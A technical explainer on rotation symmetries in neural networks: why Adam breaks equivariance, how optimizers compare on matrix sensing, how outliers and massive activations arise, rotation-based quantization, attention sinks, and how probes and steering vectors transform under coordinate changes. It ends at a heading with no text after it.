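This also happens when the rotation is a symmetry. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives an example in which the model's output is the dot product of two trainable vectors and the loss is half the output squared. If both vectors start at (1, 0), the output is 1, and rotating both to (0.71, 0.71) leaves it at 1. After one step of gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$, the output is 0.81 from either start. After one step of Adam, it is 0.81 from the first start but 0.74 from the second, so the two copies no longer compute the same function.

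### Why squaring breaks the symmetry

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call an optimizer rotation-equivariant if rotating the loss and the starting weights together rotates the whole training path. Gradient descent qualifies because the gradient of the rotated loss is $Rg$, where $R$ is the rotation:

$$Rw - \eta\, Rg = R\,(w - \eta\, g)$$

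Each step therefore ends at the rotated version of the point it would have reached without the rotation. Momentum doesn't change this, because it is a weighted sum of past gradients, which all rotate the same way.

Adam isn't equivariant under rotation because it squares the gradient coordinate by coordinate, and this doesn't commute with rotation. Squaring the coordinates of (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which a 45-degree rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, we get (0.71, 0.71), and squaring then gives (0.5, 0.5). Reordering the coordinates reorders their squares in the same way, and flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged, so Adam is still equivariant under reorderings and sign flips.

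Singh changed the starting weights of a matrix-fitting problem using either random reorderings with sign flips or random rotations. Both moved the weights about the same distance. The reorderings changed Adam's final matrix only by rounding error, while the rotations changed it by about 33%.

The same reasoning applies to rotations of a transformer's residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) notes that if two copies of a model differ by such a rotation and train on the same data in the same order, their outputs agree at every step under SGD but not under Adam. The paper treats this difference as noise and suggests that removing it could improve training.

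### Which optimizers are equivariant

Singh studies models whose weights enter only through a product $W = UV^\top$, as a head's queries and keys do. Rotating both factors to $UQ$ and $VQ$ leaves $W$ unchanged and turns the gradient $G$ of either factor into $GQ$. An optimizer that uses only the current gradient, with no memory of earlier ones, is a function $\Phi$ from gradients to updates. It is equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q$ for every rotation or reflection $Q$. Singh shows, building on a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues, that this holds exactly when

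$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\, G$$

for some matrix $H$ that depends only on $GG^\top$. The entries of $GG^\top$ are the dot products between the rows of the gradient, which rotations don't change. An equivariant rule can therefore rescale whole rows of the gradient and mix them with each other, but it can't treat the entries within a row differently.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$. The other direction has two steps:

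1. A reflection can leave every row of $G$ in place and flip all directions perpendicular to them. Since $G$ doesn't change, the update can't change either, so its rows must be combinations of the rows of $G$.
2. Two gradients whose rows have the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection. Equivariance then forces the rule to combine their rows in the same way, so $H$ can't depend on anything else.

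Applying any fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry breaks equivariance. Rotating the row $(x, 0)$ by an angle $\theta$ gives a row whose first entry is $x\cos\theta$, so equivariance requires $\phi(x \cos\theta) = \phi(x)\cos\theta$ for every angle, which holds only if $\phi(x) = cx$ for some constant $c$.

A simpler test applies to optimizers that can be described as steepest descent under some norm. These optimizers take the step that reduces the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, as measured by the norm. If rotating a matrix from the right never changes its norm, the optimizer is equivariant, provided it breaks ties consistently. Muon passes because it corresponds to the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Adam fails because it corresponds to the size of the largest entry, which rotation can change. For example, the largest entry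 of (1, 0) is 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it is 0.71. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for equivariance, since some equivariant rules, such as one that always moves uphill, don't come from a norm.

| Optimizer | How it sets the step | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Weighted sum of gradients | Yes |
| Scalar-Adam | Adam with one shared scale for all weights | Yes |
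| Muon | Gives all the main directions of the averaged gradient equal strength | Yes |
| Shampoo | Rescales along directions calculated from past gradients | Yes |
| SOAP | Runs Adam along the directions that Shampoo uses | Yes, if those directions are unique up to order and sign |
| Adam, RMSProp | A separate scale for each weight | No |
| Signum, Lion | Only the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient | No |
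| Adafactor | A scale for each weight, estimated from row and column totals | No |

SOAP is the least obvious case because it includes an ordinary coordinatewise Adam. *OmniOpt* (2026), a taxonomy of optimizers, describes SOAP as working in a rotated coordinate system. SOAP calculates its axes from the gradients, so the axes rotate with the gradients. The calculation doesn't determine the order or signs of the axes, but Adam's steps don't depend on either.

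*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) shows that SOAP, Shampoo and Muon make essentially the same update in a simplified case without averaging over time. Any gradient matrix can be written as $G = A \Sigma B^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ contain its main directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. Along SOAP's axes the gradient is just $\Sigma$, and Adam turns each nonzero strength into about 1. Rotating back gives $AB^\top$, which is also the update of Muon and Shampoo. In practice the three differ because they average over past steps in different ways. Singh also notes that the result doesn't cover some practical versions of Shampoo, which take their step sizes from Adam entry by entry.

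### Nine optimizers on one problem

Singh used matrix sensing to test whether equivariance affects the solution. The target is a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3, so all its rows are combinations of three of them. The model receives 462 measurements, each a weighted sum of the target's 1,600 entries, and fits them with a product $UV^\top$ that could have any rank up to 40. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly, so the optimizer influences which one training finds.

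Each optimizer ran with three random seeds, at the learning rate that gave the best recovery among those that fitted the data. The error below is the distance from the target divided by the target's size. Effective rank measures how many directions the solution uses.

| Optimizer | Equivariant? | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.5 |
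| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.4 |

The two groups don't overlap, even for single seeds. But they are less distinct under other conditions. Muon's error is 0.91 at the learning rate that fits the data in the fewest steps. On larger matrices, Shampoo with a fixed damping constant does worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Signum isn't equivariant, but it recovers the larger targets almost exactly if training lasts 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. Singh also built an equivariant optimizer that does worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61.

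Equivariance therefore guarantees that equivalent starting points lead to equivalent solutions, but not that those solutions are good. Their quality also depends on how quickly the optimizer builds up weak directions relative to strong ones. Gradient descent fits the strongest directions first, which suits a target with few directions. Adam scales each coordinate's step separately, so weak coordinates get large steps.

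A version of Adam with one scale per row separates these effects, because it is equivariant in this problem but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error was 0.461, about 30% of the way from Adam's error to scalar-Adam's, so most of Adam's disadvantage here comes from its uneven step sizes rather than the broken symmetry. The uneven steps also make Adam fast; scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

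The difference between Adam and gradient descent persists at small learning rates. Scalar-Adam's shared scale mainly changes how fast training moves along gradient descent's path, and in tests on satellite and aerial images, its solution approached gradient descent's as the learning rate fell. In every test, at a learning rate of one millionth, Adam's solution was at least 293 times as far from gradient descent's as scalar-Adam's was.

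### Identical transformers that grow apart

Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change the attention scores, so Singh could run the same comparison inside a transformer. The model had two layers with four heads each and learned addition modulo 47. Singh trained pairs of copies on the same data in the same order. In each test pair, one copy started with every head's queries and keys rotated together, so both copies initially computed the same function. In a control pair, one copy had random changes of about one part in ten million added to its weights, to measure how much rounding alone could make two copies differ.

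After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by about 0.4%, roughly 10,000 times the difference in the control pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query–key products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56% on average. Rotating the heads doesn't change this product, so the 56% gap is a real difference in how the two models attend to tokens.

With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. Muon's rotated pair drifted far apart, but so did its control pair, which suggests numerical instability rather than a broken symmetry. The control matters because chaotic training can separate two copies under any optimizer.

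The two Adam models' validation accuracies were within 0.0023 of each other. Both were only about 40%, so the task left plenty of room for different solutions. In a six-layer model trained on text, the outputs ended 36–37% apart, with validation losses of 1.579 and 1.585.

The solutions were also more alike than those of unrelated models. Singh aligned the heads of two text models and averaged their weights, which raised the loss by 0.052, compared with 1.72 for models from independent random starts. When the copies shared their first 300 steps of training, averaging did not raise the loss, though their query–key products still differed by 28%. The arbitrary choice of axes can therefore affect what a head computes with little effect on how well the model predicts.

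### Why some rotations slow Adam down

Maes and colleagues found that Adam works better along the usual axes than along most others, which would not be expected if its dependence on the axes only added noise. Like OrthoAdam, they ran Adam along randomly rotated axes. Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but barely affected a ResNet-50 image classifier.

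In 2023 experiments by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, fixed rotations between the residual stream and the layers left the loss almost unchanged. Those rotations mix different weights from the ones in the study above, so the two results may not conflict.

| Rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Incoming weights of one neuron; outgoing weights of one neuron; entries of one token's embedding | Loss almost unchanged |
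| "Output-wise" | All weights that lead to one output of a matrix | No significant slowdown |
| "Input-wise" | All weights that leave one input of a matrix | Some slowdown |
| "Layer-wise" | All weights in one matrix | More slowdown |
| "Global" | All weights in the model | Most slowdown |

A wider rotation can remove the compensation Adam gives to weights with small gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10 and another has a gradient of 0.1. Along the original axes, Adam's first step moves both equally far. Rotating by 45 degrees gives gradients of about 7.1 and 7.0 (up to sign), and the resulting step, converted back to the original axes, moves only the first weight. Maes and colleagues observed the same effect in GPT-2. After global rotations, Adam's estimates of squared gradients were much more alike, so its step sizes varied less.

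Rotating the whole token embedding matrix, which mixes the vectors of different tokens, slowed Adam's training more than rotating any other single layer type. Rotating only within each token's vector had no noticeable effect. Maes and colleagues suggest that this is because rare tokens receive much less gradient than common ones. A residual-stream rotation never mixes the vectors of different tokens.

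A residual-stream rotation is output-wise for matrices that read from the stream, and Maes and colleagues also found output-wise rotation harmless. It is input-wise for matrices that write to the stream, and input-wise rotation slowed training when they applied it to every matrix. The slowdown could have come from the reading matrices, where an input-wise rotation mixes the weights of different neurons, which a residual-stream rotation never does. Maes and colleagues didn't test this by rotating the writing matrices alone.

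There is also a more general reason to expect no effect. If a rotation is a symmetry, running Adam along the rotated axes is the same as running ordinary Adam from a rotated start. Initial weights are usually independent Gaussian samples, so the rotated start is as likely as the original. The rotation can therefore change individual runs but not the average result. Singh saw this in matrix sensing, where rotations changed Adam's solution by a third but left its average error at 0.54. The argument covers only rotations that every layer shares. When each layer has its own rotation, the unchanged loss is an experimental finding that the argument does not explain. Global rotations are not symmetries, so they can change Adam's average result.

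It is less clear why the usual axes work well. Theories of Adam often assume a limit on the gradient's largest entry, but global rotations lowered that entry from 0.883 to 0.015 and still slowed training. Another candidate is the total size of the loss's second derivatives. It got worse under global rotations and improved under a rotation based on the gradient's main directions, which sped up training. But it also got worse under output-wise rotations, which did not harm training. In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) propose a different indicator: how close Adam's update is to an orthogonal matrix.

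### When the data fix the axes

Adam's axes can also change the kind of solution it finds, if the data have axes of their own. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. On the original data, Adam learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one, while gradient descent learned a straight line. When they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was a worse boundary than gradient descent's.

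DePavia and colleagues prove a version of this result for sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages. For any angle up to 45 degrees, there are datasets of this kind on which the boundary always ends up as the line $x_1 = -x_2$. On these datasets, both entries of a neuron's gradient have the same sign throughout training, so each step moves the neuron's two incoming weights by equal amounts, and their direction approaches (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Under gradient descent, the boundary instead rotates with the data.

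They also show that rotating the data is equivalent to rotating the weights. Choosing Adam's axes from the gradients restores equivariance. In their experiments it also restored the bent boundary, but only when $\epsilon$ was much larger than usual. They extend their analysis to Shampoo and SOAP.

Here, unlike in the residual stream, the data exist before training and have a fixed position relative to Adam's axes. The vectors in the residual stream come from randomly initialized weights, so no direction in the stream has a meaning before training.

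### From a preference for axes to a few huge coordinates

Suppose every rotation of the residual stream is an exact symmetry, the random starting weights favour no axis, and the optimizer is equivariant. Then every rotated version of a trained model is as likely as the original, so training can't systematically favour any axis or create outliers along it. This explains why SGD produced almost no excess kurtosis in the TinyStories experiment.

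It also casts doubt on part of an explanation by Kaul and colleagues, who blame optimizers that average past gradients, past squared gradients or both. Momentum averages past gradients, which preserves equivariance. Their run with momentum had a kurtosis of 5.0, slightly above the expected 3, so something other than the momentum rule, such as rounding, may have weakly favoured the axes.

The TinyStories comparison was uneven because SGD trained for much longer than Adam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) includes an experiment without this problem. In a six-layer residual network that classified small images, SGD learned as quickly as Adam but had lower kurtosis. When the network used normalization, kurtosis under SGD fell during training.

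But an optimizer can depend on the axes without producing outliers. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by the same amount, so the change isn't concentrated in a few weights. A vector made up of equal numbers of 1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, well below the Gaussian value of 3. The neurons that DePavia and colleagues studied also approached a diagonal rather than an axis. An explanation of outliers has to show how repeated steps of this kind produce a few very large coordinates.

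*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on the identity from He and colleagues. When inputs become more similar, either the kurtosis or the correlations between coordinates must grow. The paper argues that Adam can't easily increase the correlations because it treats each coordinate separately, so the kurtosis grows instead, while SOAP can spread the increase over many directions.

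The identity does not determine which of the two grows, so the argument depends on the claim about Adam. The paper supports that claim with an approximate inequality for single steps, and concludes that optimizers with a separate scale for each weight are the worst case for outliers. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the language-model experiments of Vlassis and colleagues, in which Shampoo had larger outliers than Adam, although those experiments used a different measure.

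The slow accumulation of small, consistent gradients may also contribute. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, tracked the weights of a 51-million-parameter model under AdamW and found that a single direction accounted for 60–80% of their total movement. Gradients from individual batches were almost unrelated to this direction, but the accumulated updates clearly aligned with it. Xu attributes this to momentum, which adds up weak but consistent gradients, and to Adam's scaling, which shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients fluctuate. If many of the weights that write to one coordinate received such consistent gradients, that coordinate could keep growing. However, Xu didn't measure the coordinates of the residual stream, and the direction spans millions of weights.

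The most complete account of how one axis became special is still that of coordinate 275 in the GPT-2-sized model, where early feedback amplified a chance difference in the embedding of "the". The account covers only one coordinate in one model, but it fits the symmetry argument, because Adam treats the axes differently from other directions but treats all axes alike, so which one grows depends on chance.

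## What remains of the outliers when a trained model is rotated?

Engineers rotate the residual stream of trained transformers to remove the outlier dimensions, which makes the models easier to compress. But the long vectors that contained the outliers keep their length and their effect on later layers.

### Rounding a vector with one huge entry

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and computation. A simple 4-bit scheme takes the largest absolute value in a vector, divides it by 7, and rounds every entry to the nearest multiple of the result. One huge entry makes these multiples too far apart to represent the other entries accurately.

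Take a vector with 16 entries, one equal to 100 and fifteen equal to 1. The step is 100/7 ≈ 14.3, so all the small entries become zero. We can avoid this by first multiplying the vector by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same absolute value. It preserves lengths, and we can build it by repeated doubling:

$$H_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{2d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} H_d & H_d \\ H_d & -H_d \end{pmatrix}$$

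The 16 × 16 version contains only ¼ and −¼. Its first row is all ¼, which gives (100 + 15)/4 = 28.75. Each of the other 15 rows starts with ¼ and has eight negative entries, so the fifteen 1s contribute 7 − 8 = −1 before dividing by 4, and the result is (100 − 1)/4 = 24.75.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 100, then fifteen 1s | 28.75, then fifteen 24.75s |
| Length | 100.07 | 100.07 |
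| Largest entry | 100 | 28.75 |
| 4-bit step | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| After rounding (and rotating back) | 100, then fifteen 0s | 99.6, then fifteen 1.03s |

This example is lucky because 24.75 happens to be close to a multiple of the step. If the small entries had mixed signs, the rounding errors would typically be about as large as the entries. Rotation helps real models more reliably because their streams are wider, so each coordinate receives a smaller share of the outlier.

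Bento and Seabra show that the worst-case squared rounding error grows with the square of the largest entry. No rotation can make the largest entry smaller than the vector's length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 25.02 here. A model has to use the same rotation for every token, so it generally can't reach this limit for all of them.

A rotation can also create an outlier. The same Hadamard matrix turns a vector of sixteen 25s into one 100 and fifteen zeros. Whether a vector has an outlier therefore depends on the coordinate system.

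### Compressing models by rotating them

SliceGPT, a compression method from 2024, rotates the residual stream so that some coordinates matter little, then deletes the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, use the same symmetry for the opposite purpose, to spread the values out. They flip the signs of random coordinates before applying the Hadamard matrix, which makes it very unlikely that the rotation creates new outliers. They also rotate vectors inside the layers:

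| Vector | How QuaRot rotates it | Extra computation when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Changes the matrices that read and write it | None |
| Values | Changes each head's value and output matrices | Only to mix coordinates across heads |
| Queries and keys | Rotates both after the position embedding, so their dot product stays the same | Yes |
| MLP neurons | Rotates them after the nonlinearity and reverses this in the last matrix | Yes |

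QuaRot adds a step to the computation where the weights alone can't absorb a rotation. This lets it rotate the neurons, which no weight-space symmetry can do.

With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.10, and its average accuracy on six tasks fell from 69.8% to 65.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell less, from 77.1% to 76.0%. SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales coordinates instead of rotating them, gave the 7B model a perplexity of 83.12.

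SpinQuant (2024) trains the rotations instead of choosing them at random, according to *DFRot* (2024). It adjusts them to reduce the quantized model's error on a small set of texts while the original weights stay fixed. ReSpinQuant (2026) gives each layer its own rotation, and ParoQuant (2026) combines rotations with rescaling.

Bento and Seabra's GaugeQuant learns rotations while the model is still training. It adds a penalty on large coordinates that affects only the rotations, not the model's weights. It rotates the values and the MLP neurons but not the queries and keys, because rotary position embeddings leave too little freedom to rotate those. On Llama-2-7B, with a separate quantization step size for each group of 128 activations, it reduced 4-bit perplexity from 8.22 to 6.73. But average accuracy was 59.4%, lower than the 60.9% after the same training without rotations. On a Qwen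 model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 42.3%.

GaugeQuant failed on Llama-2-7B when it used only one step per token, reaching a perplexity of 1,923. QuaRot also uses one step per token, but its perplexity was only 8.37, even with simple rounding of the weights. GaugeQuant likely failed because it doesn't rotate the residual stream, so the outliers there remain.

### A long vector is long in any coordinates

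The largest values in the residual stream often occur at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. Llama-2-7B has at most four per text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break. The largest two average 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large at many tokens. The researchers found ten in this model, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them.

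Suppose we apply a Hadamard rotation to this model's 4,096-coordinate stream. The two massive values at the first token then contribute about ±40 and ±24 to every coordinate, which add up to about 64 or 16 in absolute value. No single coordinate stands out within that token any more, but the token's vector still has a length of about 2,970.

To test whether the massive activations matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite and average accuracy fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their average values was also harmless, leaving accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these values but not on their small variations, so they act as a constant, like a bias.

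Repeating this experiment on the rotated model requires removing the components along the two rotated directions. Setting coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the rotated model to zero would remove only two values of 64 or less. The finding describes how the model works, but setting these two coordinates to zero only makes sense as a test of it in the original coordinates.

### How a long vector attracts attention

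Tokens with massive activations often become attention sinks, which means that many heads attend to them whatever the text is about. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how this happens in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can only attend to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a particular direction.
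2. An early MLP strongly amplifies that direction. Its gate and up matrices both respond to it, and multiplying their outputs squares the response. The result is a huge vector, which the MLP adds to the stream.
3. The vector stays in the stream until a late layer adds its opposite.
4. In between, normalization divides by the vector's length, which almost erases everything else about the token. In the Llama-2-7B example, a coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. Different tokens with massive activations therefore look nearly identical to the next layer.
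5. Their keys are nearly constant too, so a head can learn queries that match them in any text.

The process doesn't depend on which token comes first. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in that position.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the attention sinks to the normalized vectors being nearly constant and sparse, with only a few large coordinates. A rotation removes the sparsity but preserves every attention score, so the sinks remain. The sinks must therefore depend on these vectors lying close to a few fixed directions, whether or not those directions are coordinate axes.

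Interventions confirm that the long vector contributes to the sinks. In Llama 3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, and no sinks formed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a single coordinate of the first token just before the MLP that creates the massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B. Lowering that coordinate from 8.81 to −7.5 or below eliminated the massive activations, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. Because 46% is still a large share, massive activations are not the only cause of the sink.

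### Can a model do without massive activations?

Some trained models barely depend on their outliers. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on many models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Perplexity rose from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. They found no clear way to predict which models would fail.

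Training a model differently can also make massive activations unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate that can shrink each head's output depending on the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation in each layer fell from an average of 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. This suggests that a head with a gate can contribute nothing without using the first token as a sink.

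Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Gate the attention output, separately for each coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
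| Train only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalizing the outputs greatly reduced the largest activation, but the sinks remained. Training only on long contexts reduced the sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold. A long vector is therefore one way to create a sink, but long vectors and sinks can each exist largely without the other.

Widely used models already include such changes. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found activations above 1,000 in Qwen3-235B but none above 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has built-in sinks that don't belong to any token, also has no massive activations. But Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss both still have outlier dimensions.

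### Are outliers only an artifact of the optimizer?

Chavan and colleagues argue that outliers are artifacts of prolonged training with AdamW and serve no necessary function. They compared three vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found larger outliers in those with more training. They traced the outliers to the directions that each weight matrix stretches most. In layer 5, the top three directions produced 14% of the largest activation in CLIP, 89% in SigLIP and 95% in SigLIP2. Their method, S2D, weakens only these directions during fine-tuning. It improved the image classification accuracy of 4-bit models by up to 7%.

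Outliers grow from one model to the next, but the three models differ in more than the amount of training, so the comparison can't show that AdamW is responsible. The proposed mechanism also doesn't depend on the coordinate axes, so it could explain why a vector is long, but not why it lies along an axis of the residual stream.

Better evidence that models don't need outliers comes from He and colleagues, who changed both the architecture and the optimizer of a 125-million-parameter model. Storing the changed model's weights and activations at 8 bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87, while the standard model's rose from 16.00 to 63.4. But a model that has outliers may still use them, even if it could have been trained without them.

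Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions control the scale of the rest of the vector. RMSNorm leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (10, 1, 1, 1) into about (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), so increasing one coordinate shrinks the others. In one model, the coordinate with the persistent outlier had a normalization gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were near 1. With such a small gain, the outlier still rescales the other coordinates but contributes little itself.

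They tested this by limiting the size of the residual stream's coordinates while training a 2-billion-parameter model. Training diverged with a limit of 100 or less, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. In a model with gated attention, training succeeded even with a limit of 10, though the loss rose slightly, from 1.957 to 1.960. When they instead added a second gate after each normalization, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951.

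The failures with strict limits show that large values can be useful during training, at least in models with no other way to control scale.

It is less clear how much models need this control. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues replaced normalization with an S-shaped function applied to each coordinate separately, which prevents one coordinate from rescaling the others, the loss rose to 2.216. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar replacement in their 7-billion-parameter model, and quality did not drop. Their learning rate was less than a tenth of the usual rate in the first study, so rescaling may matter mainly when training takes large steps. But Qiu, Huang and colleagues had to lower their own rate considerably before their model would train at all, and its loss was still high.

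A large component doesn't have to lie along a coordinate axis to make normalization scale down the rest of the vector. An axis is convenient when each coordinate has its own normalization gain, because the model can then suppress the outlier by shrinking one gain. After the gains have been folded into the weights and the residual stream rotated, the next matrices suppress the corresponding direction instead, and the rest of the vector is scaled down exactly as much as before.

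## Which measurements change when only the coordinates change?

Rotating a model's residual stream spreads out its outliers but preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two. Coordinate changes that stretch a space preserve neither, so they can alter cosine similarities, weight norms and gradient-based importance scores without changing the model's outputs.

### Probes and steering vectors

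When an invertible matrix $D$ changes the coordinates of the hidden states, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Dv$ and a probe $w$ becomes $D^{-\top}w$, where $D^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The amount by which the steering vector raises the probe's score is invariant:

$$(D^{-\top}w)^\top (Dv) = w^\top D^{-1} D\, v = w^\top v$$

The two rules agree only if $D$ is a rotation or reflection.

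For example, suppose that (1, 1) is both the probe for positive sentiment and the vector that steers towards it, while the probe (1, −1) measures formality. The table shows what happens if $D$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering vector | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
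| Sentiment probe | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Formality probe | (1, −1) | (0.5, −2) |
| Cosine between sentiment probe and steering vector | 1 | 0.47 |
| Effect of adding the steering vector | Sentiment +2, formality 0 | Sentiment +2, formality 0 |
| Effect of adding the sentiment probe instead | Sentiment +2, formality 0 | Sentiment +4.25, formality −3.75 |

Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a probe's weights to its activations. In the original coordinates, this doesn't affect formality. In the new coordinates, it changes formality almost as much as it changes sentiment, even though the network computes the same function.

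Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that the only rule that converts one into the other consistently in all coordinate systems is the rule that always returns zero. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a rule converts the probe $(1, 0)$ into the steering vector $(a, b)$. Doubling the second coordinate of every state doesn't change this probe, so it can't change the steering vector either. But it turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, 2b)$, so $b$ must be 0. Adding the first coordinate of every state to its second also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns $(a, 0)$ into $(a, a)$, so $a$ must be 0 too.

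We can convert a probe into a steering vector once we choose an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Using the probe's coefficients directly as the steering vector amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product. This conversion is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve dot products, which are rotations and reflections.

How a direction changes with the coordinates also depends on how it was found. The difference between the average states on positive and negative texts is covariant, because each average is multiplied by $D$. But researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. In the example, the sentiment probe's squared length rises from 2 to 4.25, so fitting would generally produce a different probe. Penalized fitting therefore gives equivalent probes only under rotations and reflections.

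If each coordinate is scaled to unit variance before fitting, the fitted probe no longer depends on the coordinates' original scales, but it now depends on the choice of axes. This makes scaling a poor option in the residual stream, where the symmetries are rotations.

### Steering with a probe in any coordinates

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe to a hidden state a "type mismatch" and proposes a way to avoid it. The method works on the final hidden state $\lambda$. Each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, and the model's probability for that token is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top \gamma(y))$.

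They map $\lambda$ to the average unembedding vector, weighting each token by its probability. Unembedding vectors read the hidden state, so their average changes with the coordinates as a probe does. Adding a probe to this average therefore makes sense in any coordinate system. To find the matching change $\Delta\lambda$ in the hidden state, they take small steps of size $\varepsilon$ and solve

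$$\text{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\; \Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\, w$$

where $\text{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current predictions. They prove that this "dual steering" reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change to those predictions, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

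One experiment steered the next-token prediction of Google's Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs, using a sentence that broke off after "to build and". Adding the probe directly moved a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

Ordinary steering also had few side effects for several concepts when the researchers added a difference between average hidden states. This is unsurprising given the transformation rules, because such a difference is already a writing direction.

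The equation gives equivalent results in any coordinates, but the practical algorithm doesn't quite. It adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance, so that the equation can be solved when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token, and it makes every step the same length. Both depend on the ordinary dot product, so the algorithm's path is covariant only under rotations and reflections. The experiments also cover only the last layer, while most steering is done in the middle layers.

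### How much can cosine similarity change?

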